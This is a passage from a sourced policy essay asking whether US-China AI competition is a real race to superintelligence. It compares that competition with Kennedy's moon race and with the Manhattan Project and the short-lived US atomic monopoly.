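Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further than saying that the two countries have different priorities, and claims that China isn't racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* concludes that the story of China being in such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a line that Rendall and colleagues quote in support of their own view. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which Ó hÉigeartaigh nevertheless calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

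In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke report that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think today's methods are probably inadequate for reaching it. China's leaders haven't made AGI a national target, and it is unclear whether they want it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also saw no sign of a large state investment resembling the Manhattan Project. Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted effort to centralize compute, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require.

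Chan's account supports this, describing Chinese companies as racing instead for efficiency, adoption and physical integration. They have found ways to get more out of scarce chips, for instance by storing a model's numbers less precisely, which can halve the memory it needs. They let anyone download most of their leading models for free, and they sell services around them. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have launched a phone whose AI assistant can operate apps by itself, and several Chinese companies are trying to produce humanoid robots by the thousand. Meanwhile, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Kahl also thinks the two countries are not converging on the same path.

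Beijing's restrictions on buying Nvidia's H200 chips may be the best evidence that it expects a long competition. Campbell presumes the government wanted to create demand for Chinese alternatives such as Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has about 76 percent of the H200's processing power and two-thirds of its memory bandwidth. A government that expected a decisive contest in the next two or three years would have a strong reason to take the better chips, so restricting them makes more sense if Beijing expects to compete for decades. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the restrictions would also make some sense if Beijing were racing but feared that Washington would cut off the supply halfway through.

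China could also be pursuing AGI in secret, as the US pursued the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues say only that China isn't obviously talking or behaving as if it were racing, "at any rate in public". A secret attempt would probably need an enormous number of chips, which China is short of, and large data centers, which are hard to hide from satellites. These obstacles make a secret attempt less likely but don't rule it out.

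These sources are also connected. One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors wrote the Transformer article, and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on his work. Their agreement therefore counts for less than if each had studied the Chinese evidence separately.

It is also hard to tell how much of China's approach reflects its leaders' preferences and how much reflects a shortage of money and chips. Chan says necessity is part of the explanation, since Chinese companies have less money than their American rivals and can't buy enough advanced chips to match them. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs in that position. If scarcity is the main reason, Beijing might change its priorities once Huawei can make enough good chips. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan,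 2025), Chinese policy has already swung between control and growth since 2017 as the country's view of its economy and its relative technological strength changed.

### What companies say and what the state pays for

Some Chinese companies talk about AGI much as OpenAI does. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called it the company's primary objective. At Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2025, he presented a roadmap in which AGI is a stage on the way to superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues count Alibaba among the established companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and the head of Zhipu AI also want AGI. In October 2025, NBC News reported that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues cite that story as evidence against their own view.

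Other Chinese executives are less interested in AGI. Robin Li, who runs the search and AI company Baidu, told Campbell, "I don't think about AGI a lot". He said Baidu trains models to solve problems in its applications. Yan Junjie, the chief executive of MiniMax, talked to Campbell about revenue and keeping costs down.

Chinese companies that do want AGI have less to spend on it than American ones. Transformer reports that Zhipu raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Alibaba, which is much richer than Zhipu, promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is less than a tenth of what the four American companies plan to spend in 2026 alone.

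The people building these models may feel they are in a race whatever their government thinks. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote a blog post that spread widely in China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu expected AI to match his own programming within a year and saw no point in slowing down, since other companies' models would replace him anyway. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote. He especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and thought it should be cheap and openly available to everyone. So he was competing to prevent a winner, and would presumably be satisfied if nobody ever got a decisive strategic advantage.

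The Chinese state does pay for some AGI research. The best example is BigAI, a state-sponsored institute in Beijing with about 300 researchers, led by Zhu Songchun, who previously ran an AI research center at the University of California, Los Angeles. But Zhu thinks that large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, will never achieve true intelligence. His team is building an AI character called TongTong, which lives in a virtual city and has drives of its own. According to Campbell, Zhu compares its reasoning to a six-year-old's. Zhu expects AGI to spread gradually through industry, without a sudden breakthrough like the Manhattan Project's, which would mean there is no single moment when anyone reaches it.

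Most of the state support that Campbell describes goes to industry. Every city and region offers incentives to AI startups. In Shanghai, the robot maker Agibot pays no tax or rent on its premises. Chip companies get tax breaks for research, and the draft five-year plan suggested increasing them.

However, the distinction between what companies want and what the state wants isn't firm. Subsidized chips and engineers can end up at DeepSeek or Alibaba, so Beijing may be helping to build AGI without having decided to. If a Chinese company succeeded, the government could probably get hold of the result. American planners therefore can't ignore Alibaba's roadmap just because it isn't official policy.

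Beijing wants AI for its armed forces. Chinese military writers use "intelligentized" to describe warfare in which AI does much of the sensing, deciding and fighting, and the government's 2019 defense white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. In September 2025 the army paraded smart tanks, robot dogs and lasers for shooting down drone swarms through Tiananmen Square. A former Chinese officer told Campbell that AI "features very prominently" in the country's military strategy. This is good evidence that China is in an arms race with the United States, but little evidence that it is racing to build superintelligence, since an army can use robot dogs and drone swarms without AGI.

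China seems uninterested in racing, but that does not mean it wants to slow down. In February 2026 the state-run China Daily interviewed Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who wanted safety to come first (*Superintelligence development*, 2026). But Beijing has also dismissed some warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026).

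### How people in both countries read DeepSeek

DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 prompted much talk about who was winning. Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. China's state news agency, Xinhua, celebrated R1 as having come out of nowhere and put China ahead of the United States.

In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) studied how people in the two countries discussed DeepSeek in the following months. They compared US government texts with Xinhua's website, and the American forum Reddit with Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They found three recurring themes (sovereignty, scale and openness) and connected each to something physical: chips, data centers and the files that contain a model.

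The theme of sovereignty centered on the Nvidia H800, the chip DeepSeek used to train R1. Nvidia had reduced its specifications so that it could legally sell the chip in China. Liu and Widder summarize the main interpretation in each group roughly as follows:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Government or state media** | Export controls are leaking | The American blockade has failed |
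| **Online public** | What this means for Nvidia's share price | China still depends on Nvidia's software |

A House committee accused Nvidia of skirting the export controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. American officials saw DeepSeek's success as a reason to tighten controls, while Xinhua took it as proof that controls couldn't hold China back. Reddit users discussed Nvidia's shares, which lost nearly $600 billion in value on January 27. Engineers on Zhihu cheered for DeepSeek but pointed out that it still relied on CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia's chips.

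R1 also seemed to show that a lab could compete with far less compute than people had assumed. But neither government gave up on scale. American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made it even more urgent to build data centers and power plants.

Liu and Widder conclude that talk of a race helps create one. Governments use it to justify spending and restrictions, then treat those measures as proof that the race exists. That seems right, but once two countries start spending money on a race, they are in one, even if they talked themselves into it.

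The study also slightly complicates Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, because Xinhua was tracking who was ahead too. But a news agency can be proud that a Chinese company has overtaken its American rivals even if its government has no plan to reach superintelligence first.

Comparing texts shows what officials and state media wanted their audiences to hear, but it can't settle what either government intends. Xinhua would have celebrated R1 whether China's leaders wanted AGI or only cheap software for their factories. Reddit and Zhihu users don't make policy, and they aren't a representative sample of their countries. People on Chinese platforms also write with the censors in mind. Liu Shengyu broke off his blog post just after describing a possible communist future, saying he worried the rest wouldn't get through. Budgets and chip orders would be better evidence of Beijing's intentions.

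### What follows if the goals differ

Suppose that in 2030 American companies have the most capable models and China has met its 90 percent target for AI use. Each country would have met its own goal and could declare victory. But Americans could still decide they were losing if they looked at the number of robots in Chinese factories, as could Chinese officials if they looked at the number of chips in American data centers.

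Their goals do conflict in places. Sacks wants the world to run on American technology, while China wants to do without it at home and sell its own abroad, so they can't both win the same customer. The Trump administration's interest in AGI is also uneven. Krishnan, the White House adviser, has called the idea that AGI is imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", as Transformer reports. China is competing for the markets that he and Sacks want to win, and for military advantage. It is least clear that China is competing in the race to superintelligence, which is the only contest that might have a finish line.

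Some Americans want their country to move closer to China's goals. Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes a letter in which Dan Wang advises the US to generate more power, revive manufacturing and get companies and workers to use AI, nearly all of which a Chinese planner could also support.

If superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage, China could lose even if only the United States were trying to build it. But in that case, the United States could spend an extra year on safety tests without giving China the advantage, provided that Chinese labs couldn't catch up in that year and that American racing hadn't already drawn China in. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think there is a race to AGI, but say it is among American companies. Those companies would still have reasons to hurry if China dropped out.

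## Did the moon landing end the space race?

The moon landing ended the race to put people on the moon, and hardly anyone disputes that the United States won it. But the United States and the Soviet Union kept competing in space for two more decades, and NASA now says it is in a second moon race, against China. The *AI Action Plan*, as quoted by Arbel and Tokson, says America must win in AI "just like we won the space race", but that victory was narrower than the comparison suggests.

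### How Kennedy chose the finish line

The Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit in October 1957, and the first person, Yuri Gagarin, on April 12, 1961. At that point the space race had no agreed end point. Both sides had achieved firsts, but people remembered the Soviet ones.

Eight days after Gagarin's flight, President John F. Kennedy wanted a space race that America could win but had not yet decided which one. In his *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961), he asked Lyndon Johnson whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in space, a trip around the moon, a rocket that landed on the moon, or a rocket that took a man there and back. He also asked whether there was any other program "which promises dramatic results in which we could win".

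Wernher von Braun, who ran the center that built NASA's big rockets, went through the options in a letter to Johnson, *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* (1961). The Soviets already had a rocket that could lift 14,000 pounds into orbit, enough to launch a small laboratory or land instruments on the moon. Landing a man and bringing him home would take a rocket about ten times as powerful. The Americans didn't have one, and von Braun thought the Soviets probably didn't either, so the two countries would start roughly level on that goal.

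Here are his estimates beside what happened later:

| Kennedy's option | American chances, according to von Braun | Who did it first |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory in space | Not good | Soviet Union, 1971 |
| Landing instruments on the moon | "Sporting" | Soviet Union, 1966 |
| Sending people around the moon | "Sporting" | United States, 1968 |
| Landing people and bringing them back | "Excellent" | United States, 1969 |

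Each country won two of the four. If Kennedy had announced a race to build a space laboratory, people might now remember a Soviet victory, although NASA would presumably have built one sooner in that case.

Von Braun had a stake in the answer because his center would build the giant rocket. Others were less confident. In *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, Dryden saw only "a chance" of being first, and only with a determined national effort. In *Evaluation of Space Program* (1961), Johnson conceded that the Soviets might have a head start even on a crewed landing, but said the United States could "conceivably" get there first by 1966 or 1967.

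Johnson supported a strong effort in space mainly because he thought other nations would "align themselves with the country which they believe will be the world leader". He also warned that without it, the Soviet lead in space and influence over "men's minds" would soon be too great to overcome. Some people now say the same about AI. Nobody can test Johnson's warning, because the United States made the effort.

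On May 25, 1961, Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the moon before the end of the decade. He said no space project of the period would be "more impressive to mankind", a line quoted in DPLA's *International Politics*. NASA had been considering 1967 as the target. *The NASA Position* cites some evidence that planners picked that year because they expected a Soviet spectacle for the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution. The White House agreed to promise the end of the decade instead, which gave NASA two more years. Apollo 11 landed on July 20, 1969, too late for the 1967 target but within Kennedy's deadline.

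### Why the landing worked as a finish line

Kennedy explained what he wanted from the moon program in a budget meeting he secretly taped on November 21, 1962. James Webb, the head of NASA, thought the goal should be "preeminence in space", with the landing as one part of it. Kennedy disagreed. According to the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House* (1962), he said that Americans had been calling themselves preeminent for five years "and nobody believes it", because the Soviets had the booster and the satellite. He said of a particle accelerator at Stanford, which was costing $125 million and was supposedly the best in the world, "I'm sorry, that's wonderful, but nobody knows anything about it!"

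Kennedy's objection to preeminence also applies to "dominance" in AI. The public has to rely on experts to judge it, and they disagree. A moon landing was much easier to judge. Hundreds of millions of people watched Apollo 11 on television, the date was certain, and the Soviets could track the flight for themselves. Only one country could be first. The Soviet Union had also encouraged people to see space achievements as a contest between political systems by presenting its own successes as proof of communism's superiority. Kennedy told Webb that the Soviets had "made this a test of the system".

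"I'm not that interested in space," Kennedy said, and he thought the only justification for spending so much so quickly was to beat the Soviets. He had already given Apollo the highest national priority in April 1962, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 144* (National Archives, 1962). He told Webb that communications and weather satellites were desirable, "but they can wait", although Johnson's report had named them as areas where the United States could gain a worldwide advantage fairly soon. These satellites have probably done more for most people than the landing did, but they would not have drawn the same audience or been seen as winning the space race.

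By September 1963 Kennedy was less sure. In another taped conversation with Webb, he worried that unless the program had a military use it would "look like a stunt", according to the JFK Library (2011). Two days later he proposed a joint American and Soviet expedition at the United Nations and asked why the first flight to the moon should be "a matter of national competition". Moscow didn't take up the offer. Kennedy died two months later, and Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without its consent.

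The moon landing was a finish line because governments and the public had come to treat it as one. President Kennedy, who set the goal, was willing to make it a joint mission with the Soviet Union. If the two countries had gone together, the same landing could have happened on the same day without either of them winning.

### What the landing settled

Kennedy started the race without Soviet agreement. The Soviet leadership formally committed to landing a cosmonaut on the moon only in August 1964, more than three years after his speech, and then divided the work among rival design bureaus. The Soviet moon rocket, the N1, flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972 and failed every time. The second failure wrecked the launch pad less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed. The last two flights came after the Americans had won, and the Soviets gave up on the N1 in 1974.

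Soviet officials publicly denied that they had ever been racing to land anyone on the moon. Many people in the West believed them until 1989, when the Soviet press began to describe the failed moon program. The denial is good evidence that the landing was decisive, since a country has little reason to deny having competed unless people will think it lost. But a loser can always claim that it had a different goal. If an American company announced AGI tomorrow, Beijing could make that claim with more justification, since AGI doesn't seem to be its main goal.

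The Soviet Union moved on to space stations. It launched the first, Salyut 1, in 1971, and its cosmonauts later set a series of endurance records. NASA flew its own station, Skylab, in 1973 and 1974. Axios calls the space race "inconclusive" and says that both countries then retreated from human exploration for decades. That is true of the moon, which no one has visited since December 1972, but both countries kept sending people into orbit. In July 1975 an American Apollo capsule docked with a Soviet Soyuz and the crews shook hands, which some histories treat as the end of the space race.

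The two countries' armed forces kept competing in space after 1975, until about the time the Soviet Union collapsed. The Soviet Union tested weapons against satellites until 1982. President Ronald Reagan announced a plan for missile defenses in space in 1983, and in 1985 an American fighter pilot destroyed a satellite with a missile.

The landing therefore had three of the properties an end point needs: both sides could observe it, it had a date, and only one side could do it first. It lasted only as a record. The United States will always have been first, but within a few years it could no longer land anyone on the Moon. From 2011, when the space shuttle retired, until 2020, NASA had to buy seats on Russian spacecraft to get its astronauts into orbit.

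### The second race to the moon

In July 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that China would certainly land people on the moon and that the only question was whether Americans would return first. He said the gap was "months, not years", according to IANS's *US in renewed Moon race with China, timeline now measured in months* (2026).

The United States has flown more of its hardware than China has. Artemis II took four astronauts around the moon in April 2026, according to Smith's *China Plans "Two Launches, Lunar Orbit Rendezvous" to Land Taikonauts on Moon* (2026). Artemis III will stay in Earth orbit, where its crew will practice docking with the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are building. Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) reports that the mission is on track to launch in the middle of 2027. NASA wants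 to land people in 2028 and will choose between the two landers after tests, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

China's moon rocket, the Long March 10, has not yet made a full flight. A version for Earth orbit is due to carry the new Mengzhou crew capsule to China's space station in early 2027, as Newman (2026) reports in *La course à la Lune avec les États-Unis s'intensifie*. Chinese engineers plan to land an uncrewed craft in 2028, rehearse the whole mission in 2029 and then send a crew. The official target is "before 2030", but a leaked slide reportedly gave the date as before the end of 2030. In *China lays out plans to land astronauts on the moon 'before 2030'*, Wall (2026) suspects that officials chose the wording carefully.

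Both countries are behind schedule with the robotic missions that are supposed to go first. China postponed its Chang'e-7 mission until at least 2027, hours before a planned August launch. NASA had advertised up to four robotic landings for 2026, but none of the landers had left Earth by late October. Foust (2026), in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*, describes the two competitors as "only slowly getting out of the starting blocks".

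The Chinese commentator Hu Xijin still thinks the Americans are more likely to land first. SpaceX tests its Starship far more often than China tests the Long March 10, he says, although SpaceX hasn't yet publicly demonstrated the in-orbit refueling that a Starship landing requires. In *中国最新亮出载人登月方案，美国却在冲刺中岔气* (2026), he also argues that China is following its own needs and timetable, while Washington has turned a scientific project into a geopolitical one. There is some support for this argument, though it may sound like the old Soviet denial. China has kept the same target since 2023, while NASA's date has slipped from 2024 to 2028.

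Isaacman says that American leadership in general is at risk. According to Foust, he told a conference that "the impact is felt around the world" if Chinese astronauts land on the moon before Americans return. On that view, the United States could lose a moon race even though it landed 60 years before China, so its victory in 1969 can't have settled who leads in space.

NASA says its goal is now a permanent base on the moon. "This will not be a repeat of flags and footprints," its chief, Isaacman, said in October, according to Newsweek's *NASA Chief Warns China Is Closing Gap in 'New Space Race'* (2026). China also wants a settlement, by 2040, and both countries are interested in the south pole, where ice could supply water, air and rocket fuel, according to CNN's *This year could mark a space-race tipping point* (2026).

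Being early could have some practical value there. Isaacman claimed that Chang'e-7, had it landed, might have denied the United States one of the few good sites. But the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory on the moon, and a country with a base would have to supply and fund it every year. The new contest has a clear first event, the next landing, but no obvious end after that. AI could easily follow the same pattern, with a celebrated first and then years of rivalry over how to use it.

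### Could anyone declare a finish line for AI?

The space race had no finish line for its first three and a half years, from Sputnik to Kennedy's speech. Kennedy then made a Moon landing the goal without asking the Soviet Union. Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that "the Space Race" made intuitive sense because the objective was clear, and Arbel and Tokson contrast its "flag-on-the-Moon moment" with AI, which has none. They are right about the 1960s, but an American president could in principle set a finish line for AI, as Kennedy did for space.

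When Americans called DeepSeek's R1 model a "Sputnik moment" in January 2025, they compared the AI race to the start of the space race but not to its end. The comparison was also loose. Sputnik was the first satellite, and anyone with a suitable radio could hear it pass overhead. R1 showed that a Chinese company had mastered a kind of reasoning model that OpenAI had released four months earlier, as Arbel and Tokson point out. Its importance depended on arguments about chips and training costs, and each government drew the conclusion it already favored. Six months later, the *AI Action Plan* called for dominance, which is close to the goal that Webb had proposed and Kennedy had rejected.

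AI has had public victories that were easier to judge, and one of them apparently made the competition more intense. In March 2016, Google's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in a televised match that was decisive for Go. China published its national AI plan in 2017, and the Chinese investor Kai-Fu Lee later described AlphaGo's victories as China's Sputnik moment.

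Governments could choose something more ambitious, such as an AI system that designs a cure for a named disease, proven in a clinical trial, or one that runs a factory for a year without human workers. Either would be much easier to recognize than AGI. The two governments could agree on judges, or one government could announce the challenge and hope the world takes an interest.

But a rival might match an AI milestone within months. Apollo looks so conclusive partly because no other country has landed anyone on the moon in 57 years. If a Chinese system passed the same test four months after an American one, few people would think the AI race was over. Four months might be enough for prestige, though. Kennedy told Webb that coming second by six months would be "very serious".

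A bigger difficulty is that the loser has to be willing to stop. The Soviet Union could give up on the moon because staying away did it little harm. A country that lost a race to automate factories or find holes in computer networks would have good reason to keep going, since it would still need automated factories and secure networks. Governments could probably accept defeat in an AI contest only if the prize had little practical value, and then they would keep competing over everything else. The first atomic test is a closer comparison for a capability that every rival needs.

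The best case for the space race analogy is that racing has real effects on prestige and mobilization, even without a permanent victory. Johnson argued that countries side with the expected winner, which applies fairly well to governments now deciding whose AI to buy. Webb suggested to Kennedy that the president might have done less well in the Cuban missile crisis if John Glenn hadn't orbited the Earth first, though Webb was defending his budget at the time. NASA's annual budget grew from about $1 billion in 1961 to more than $5 billion in 1965. Isaacman says much the same about the present: "Absent that global competition, very little of the progress that we have made" would be possible. Even Axios, which thinks the AI race is largely a fiction, grants that it "marshals money and minds".

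The need to mobilize the country is a weaker argument for setting a finish line in AI than it was for Apollo. There was no market for moon landings, so the government had to pay for them, whereas American companies are already spending heavily on AI without a presidential deadline. A finish line can persuade a country to hurry, but it also gives the country a reason to stop paying once it gets there. After the US won the race to the moon, NASA canceled its last three planned landings, and by the mid-1970s its budget had fallen to well under half of its peak, adjusted for inflation.

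Apollo is also a poor precedent for cutting corners. At the 1962 meeting, Kennedy asked whether another $440 million would bring the landing forward by six months. Webb doubted that it would save much time. Robert Seamans, NASA's associate administrator, warned that a crash program that runs into trouble can take longer than a "better paced" one. In January 1967 a fire during a launchpad test killed three astronauts, and NASA spent most of the next two years redesigning the capsule before flying a crew. It then flew four crewed test missions before Apollo 11 and still beat the Soviet Union to a crewed landing.

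## What did the first atomic test decide?

The first atomic test, code-named Trinity, proved that the bomb worked and gave the United States a monopoly that lasted four years. The Manhattan Project carried out the test in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945. It didn't settle the race with Germany, which had dropped out long before, or with the Soviet Union, which was just getting started. Every great power had a practical use for atomic bombs, so if any single technical event could have given one country a permanent advantage, this test was a likely candidate.

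### The race against Germany

In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". That was a year before the Americans expected to have their own bombs. Compton had no intelligence reports to support this, as Wellerstein (2015) explains in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* He assumed that German physicists were as good as American ones and might have started earlier. The warning also helped him argue for speeding up his own program.

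That same year, German officials decided that a bomb would take an immense effort that Germany could hardly spare, and that no other country was likely to build one either. So Germany stopped trying at about the time the United States started racing in earnest.

The Americans took more than two years to be sure of this. British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German program was making no meaningful progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely but refused to rule it out. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was describing the race in the past tense.

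In November 1944, scientists traveling with the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even on reactors. Samuel Goudsmit, their scientific leader, later pointed out that this was eight months before the Trinity test (quoted in Quinn, 2014, *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*). According to Wellerstein, Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos once it was clear there was no German rival. The others finished the bomb, and the United States used it against Japan, which, as CERN Courier notes, lacked the resources to make one.

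Even if China isn't racing to superintelligence, as some argue, finding that out might not slow the Americans down much. Groves kept going for more than a year after the British told him he had no serious rival, because nobody could prove it. Nearly all the scientists kept working even after there was proof. American officials will probably never get to search Chinese laboratories as Goudsmit searched German ones, so their doubts could last even longer.

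### How long the monopoly lasted

A few days after Trinity, at the Potsdam conference, President Harry Truman told Joseph Stalin that the United States had a big new weapon. Stalin already knew about it from his spies. That evening he ordered his scientists to work faster, according to The Past's *The ultimate arms race*.

According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, predicted in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. They were about right, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, four years and six weeks after Trinity.

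The CIA's analysts did much worse, even though they had more information. Here are their forecasts beside the number of American warheads at the time. The forecasts come from Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) and Burr (2009). The warhead counts come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*.

| Year | American warheads | When the CIA expected a Soviet bomb |
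|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | (no forecast; the CIA did not exist yet) |
| 1946 | 9 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1947 | 13 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| 1948 | 50 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 1949 | 170 | Most probably mid-1953 |

The analysts repeated their 1953 estimate for the first Soviet bomb five days before the Soviet test in 1949, and again on September 20, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it. The CIA's director told Congress that the estimate was off by only a few months. That understated the error even against the agency's earliest possible date, and the date it had called most probable was almost four years off. Americans had earlier feared a German bomb in 1943, but Germany never built one.

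Steury attributes the second mistake mainly to a misjudgment of the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain had taken control of most of the world's rich ore, and Western governments restricted exports of equipment for processing it. Analysts assumed these controls were working, but the Soviets were mining poorer ore in the Urals that was good enough.

There was evidence of this at the time. A chemical engineer in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that his plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium to the Soviet Union every month, when the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Nobody needed that much pure calcium except to extract uranium metal, and it was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium a month. But the analysts trusted their geological estimate that the Soviets didn't have that much ore, and concluded that the program was going badly. Anyone who now estimates China's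 progress by assuming it lacks the chips it isn't supposed to have could make the same mistake.

The analysts also based their Soviet timeline on the American project. The Soviets could go faster because they had spies inside the Manhattan Project, information the Americans had published, and captured German scientists. According to Lynceans, the first Soviet bomb may have been very similar to the one dropped on Nagasaki. Burr estimates that the spying saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years, but it would still have been temporary.

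The Soviets also knew for certain that a bomb could be made to work, an advantage that no amount of secrecy could have denied them. Arbel and Tokson describe something similar in AI. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said little about its methods. But other labs could see that the approach worked, which had been the main uncertainty, and they redirected their efforts toward it. In both cases, the leader's success removed much of the risk for those who followed.

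### What the United States got from it

American officials tried to use the monopoly to win diplomatic concessions, with little success. At a foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes told his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, to stop stalling or "I am going to pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket". Molotov responded with jokes about the bomb. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* cites the historian Gregg Herken's view that Molotov was deliberately showing that the threat wouldn't work.

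Historians disagree about when this kind of diplomacy began. Gar Alperovitz argued in 1965 that American leaders bombed Hiroshima largely to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. Many later historians think ending the war was the main reason and any effect on Moscow was a secondary benefit. But even on Alperovitz's account, the Soviets didn't become easier to deal with.

The United States also failed to get an agreement on its own terms. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan to put all dangerous atomic work under an international authority. Atomic Archive's *The Beginnings of the Cold War* explains that the plan would have stopped the Soviet program and left the United States with decisive nuclear superiority while the details were worked out. The Soviets rejected it. For them, accepting would have meant stopping while they were behind, and they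 had good reason to think they could catch up.

In February 1948, communists backed by Moscow took power in Czechoslovakia. On June 24, Soviet forces cut the road and rail links between Berlin and the West, according to the Ford Library Museum's timeline. The United States had about 50 atomic bombs that year and the Soviet Union had none. Truman sent B-29s to Britain, the same type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, though these couldn't carry atomic bombs. They may have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the planes supplying the city, but he still kept up the blockade for almost eleven months.

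The monopoly may still have been worth something. Congress wanted to bring the troops home and cut military spending, and the bomb probably made that feel safer. It may also have kept Stalin from doing worse things than blockading Berlin, but nobody knows what he would have done without it. The CIA's analysts, who were so wrong about the Soviet bomb, consistently judged that the Soviets were unlikely to attack the West, and Steury reports that later research has vindicated that judgment. If Stalin had no plans to attack, the bomb did less to keep the peace, unless it was what deterred him from making such plans.

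The best evidence that the US nuclear monopoly restrained Stalin is what he did after it ended. Burr writes that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support Kim Il-Sung's plan to invade South Korea, which Kim carried out in June 1950. This isn't conclusive, because the communists had also won the civil war in China in 1949, and that alone might have made Stalin bolder. Still, it is reasonable to think that the monopoly gave the United States some protection for four years, though it came nowhere near giving it control over Soviet behavior.

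### Why the United States didn't attack

Arbel and Tokson argue that a country can permanently win an arms race only by using its lead to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to compete, or threaten it with annihilation until it submits. The United States was in a better position to try this in the late 1940s than any country has been since, and some people thought it should.

Groves wrote in early 1946 that if Americans were ruthlessly realistic, they would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it got far enough to threaten them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a famous campaigner against nuclear weapons, argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, suggested in a speech that the United States might start a war to bring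 about peace, and the administration disowned his remarks. A few days later, the Air Force suspended the head of its war college for talking to a reporter about bombing Soviet atomic sites.

Truman's advisers considered a surprise attack on the Soviet Union in NSC 68, the secret policy paper they wrote in April 1950 in response to the Soviet bomb. They rejected it partly on moral grounds, because they thought many Americans would find it repugnant. They also doubted it would succeed, because they didn't expect atomic strikes alone to make the Soviet leaders surrender or to keep the Soviet army from taking over most of Europe and Asia. The paper called instead for a huge increase in military spending.

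The small size of the early US arsenal helps explain the second objection. The United States had 9 bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947, when the Soviet Union had none. It could have done terrible damage to a few Soviet cities, but it couldn't have disarmed or occupied a country that size, so it couldn't be sure of winning. CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* estimates that by 1950 the United States had 299 bombs and the Soviet Union had about 5, so the Soviets might have answered an attack with nuclear weapons of their own.

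Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for racing to superintelligence has a similar problem. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume the United States could build superintelligence without China attacking first, and could then either frighten Beijing into accepting American terms or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. Truman had a monopoly on atomic weapons and didn't think he could do either to the Soviet Union. Superintelligence might give a president much better options than Truman had. But a country could build it first, find that it had to start a war to keep its lead, and decide not to.

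### How the target moved

After the Soviet test, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. It gets much of its energy from fusing atoms instead of splitting them and can be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. The United States tested a full-scale device on November 1, 1952. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1953, "a scant nine months" later, according to the CIA's historians, quoted in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

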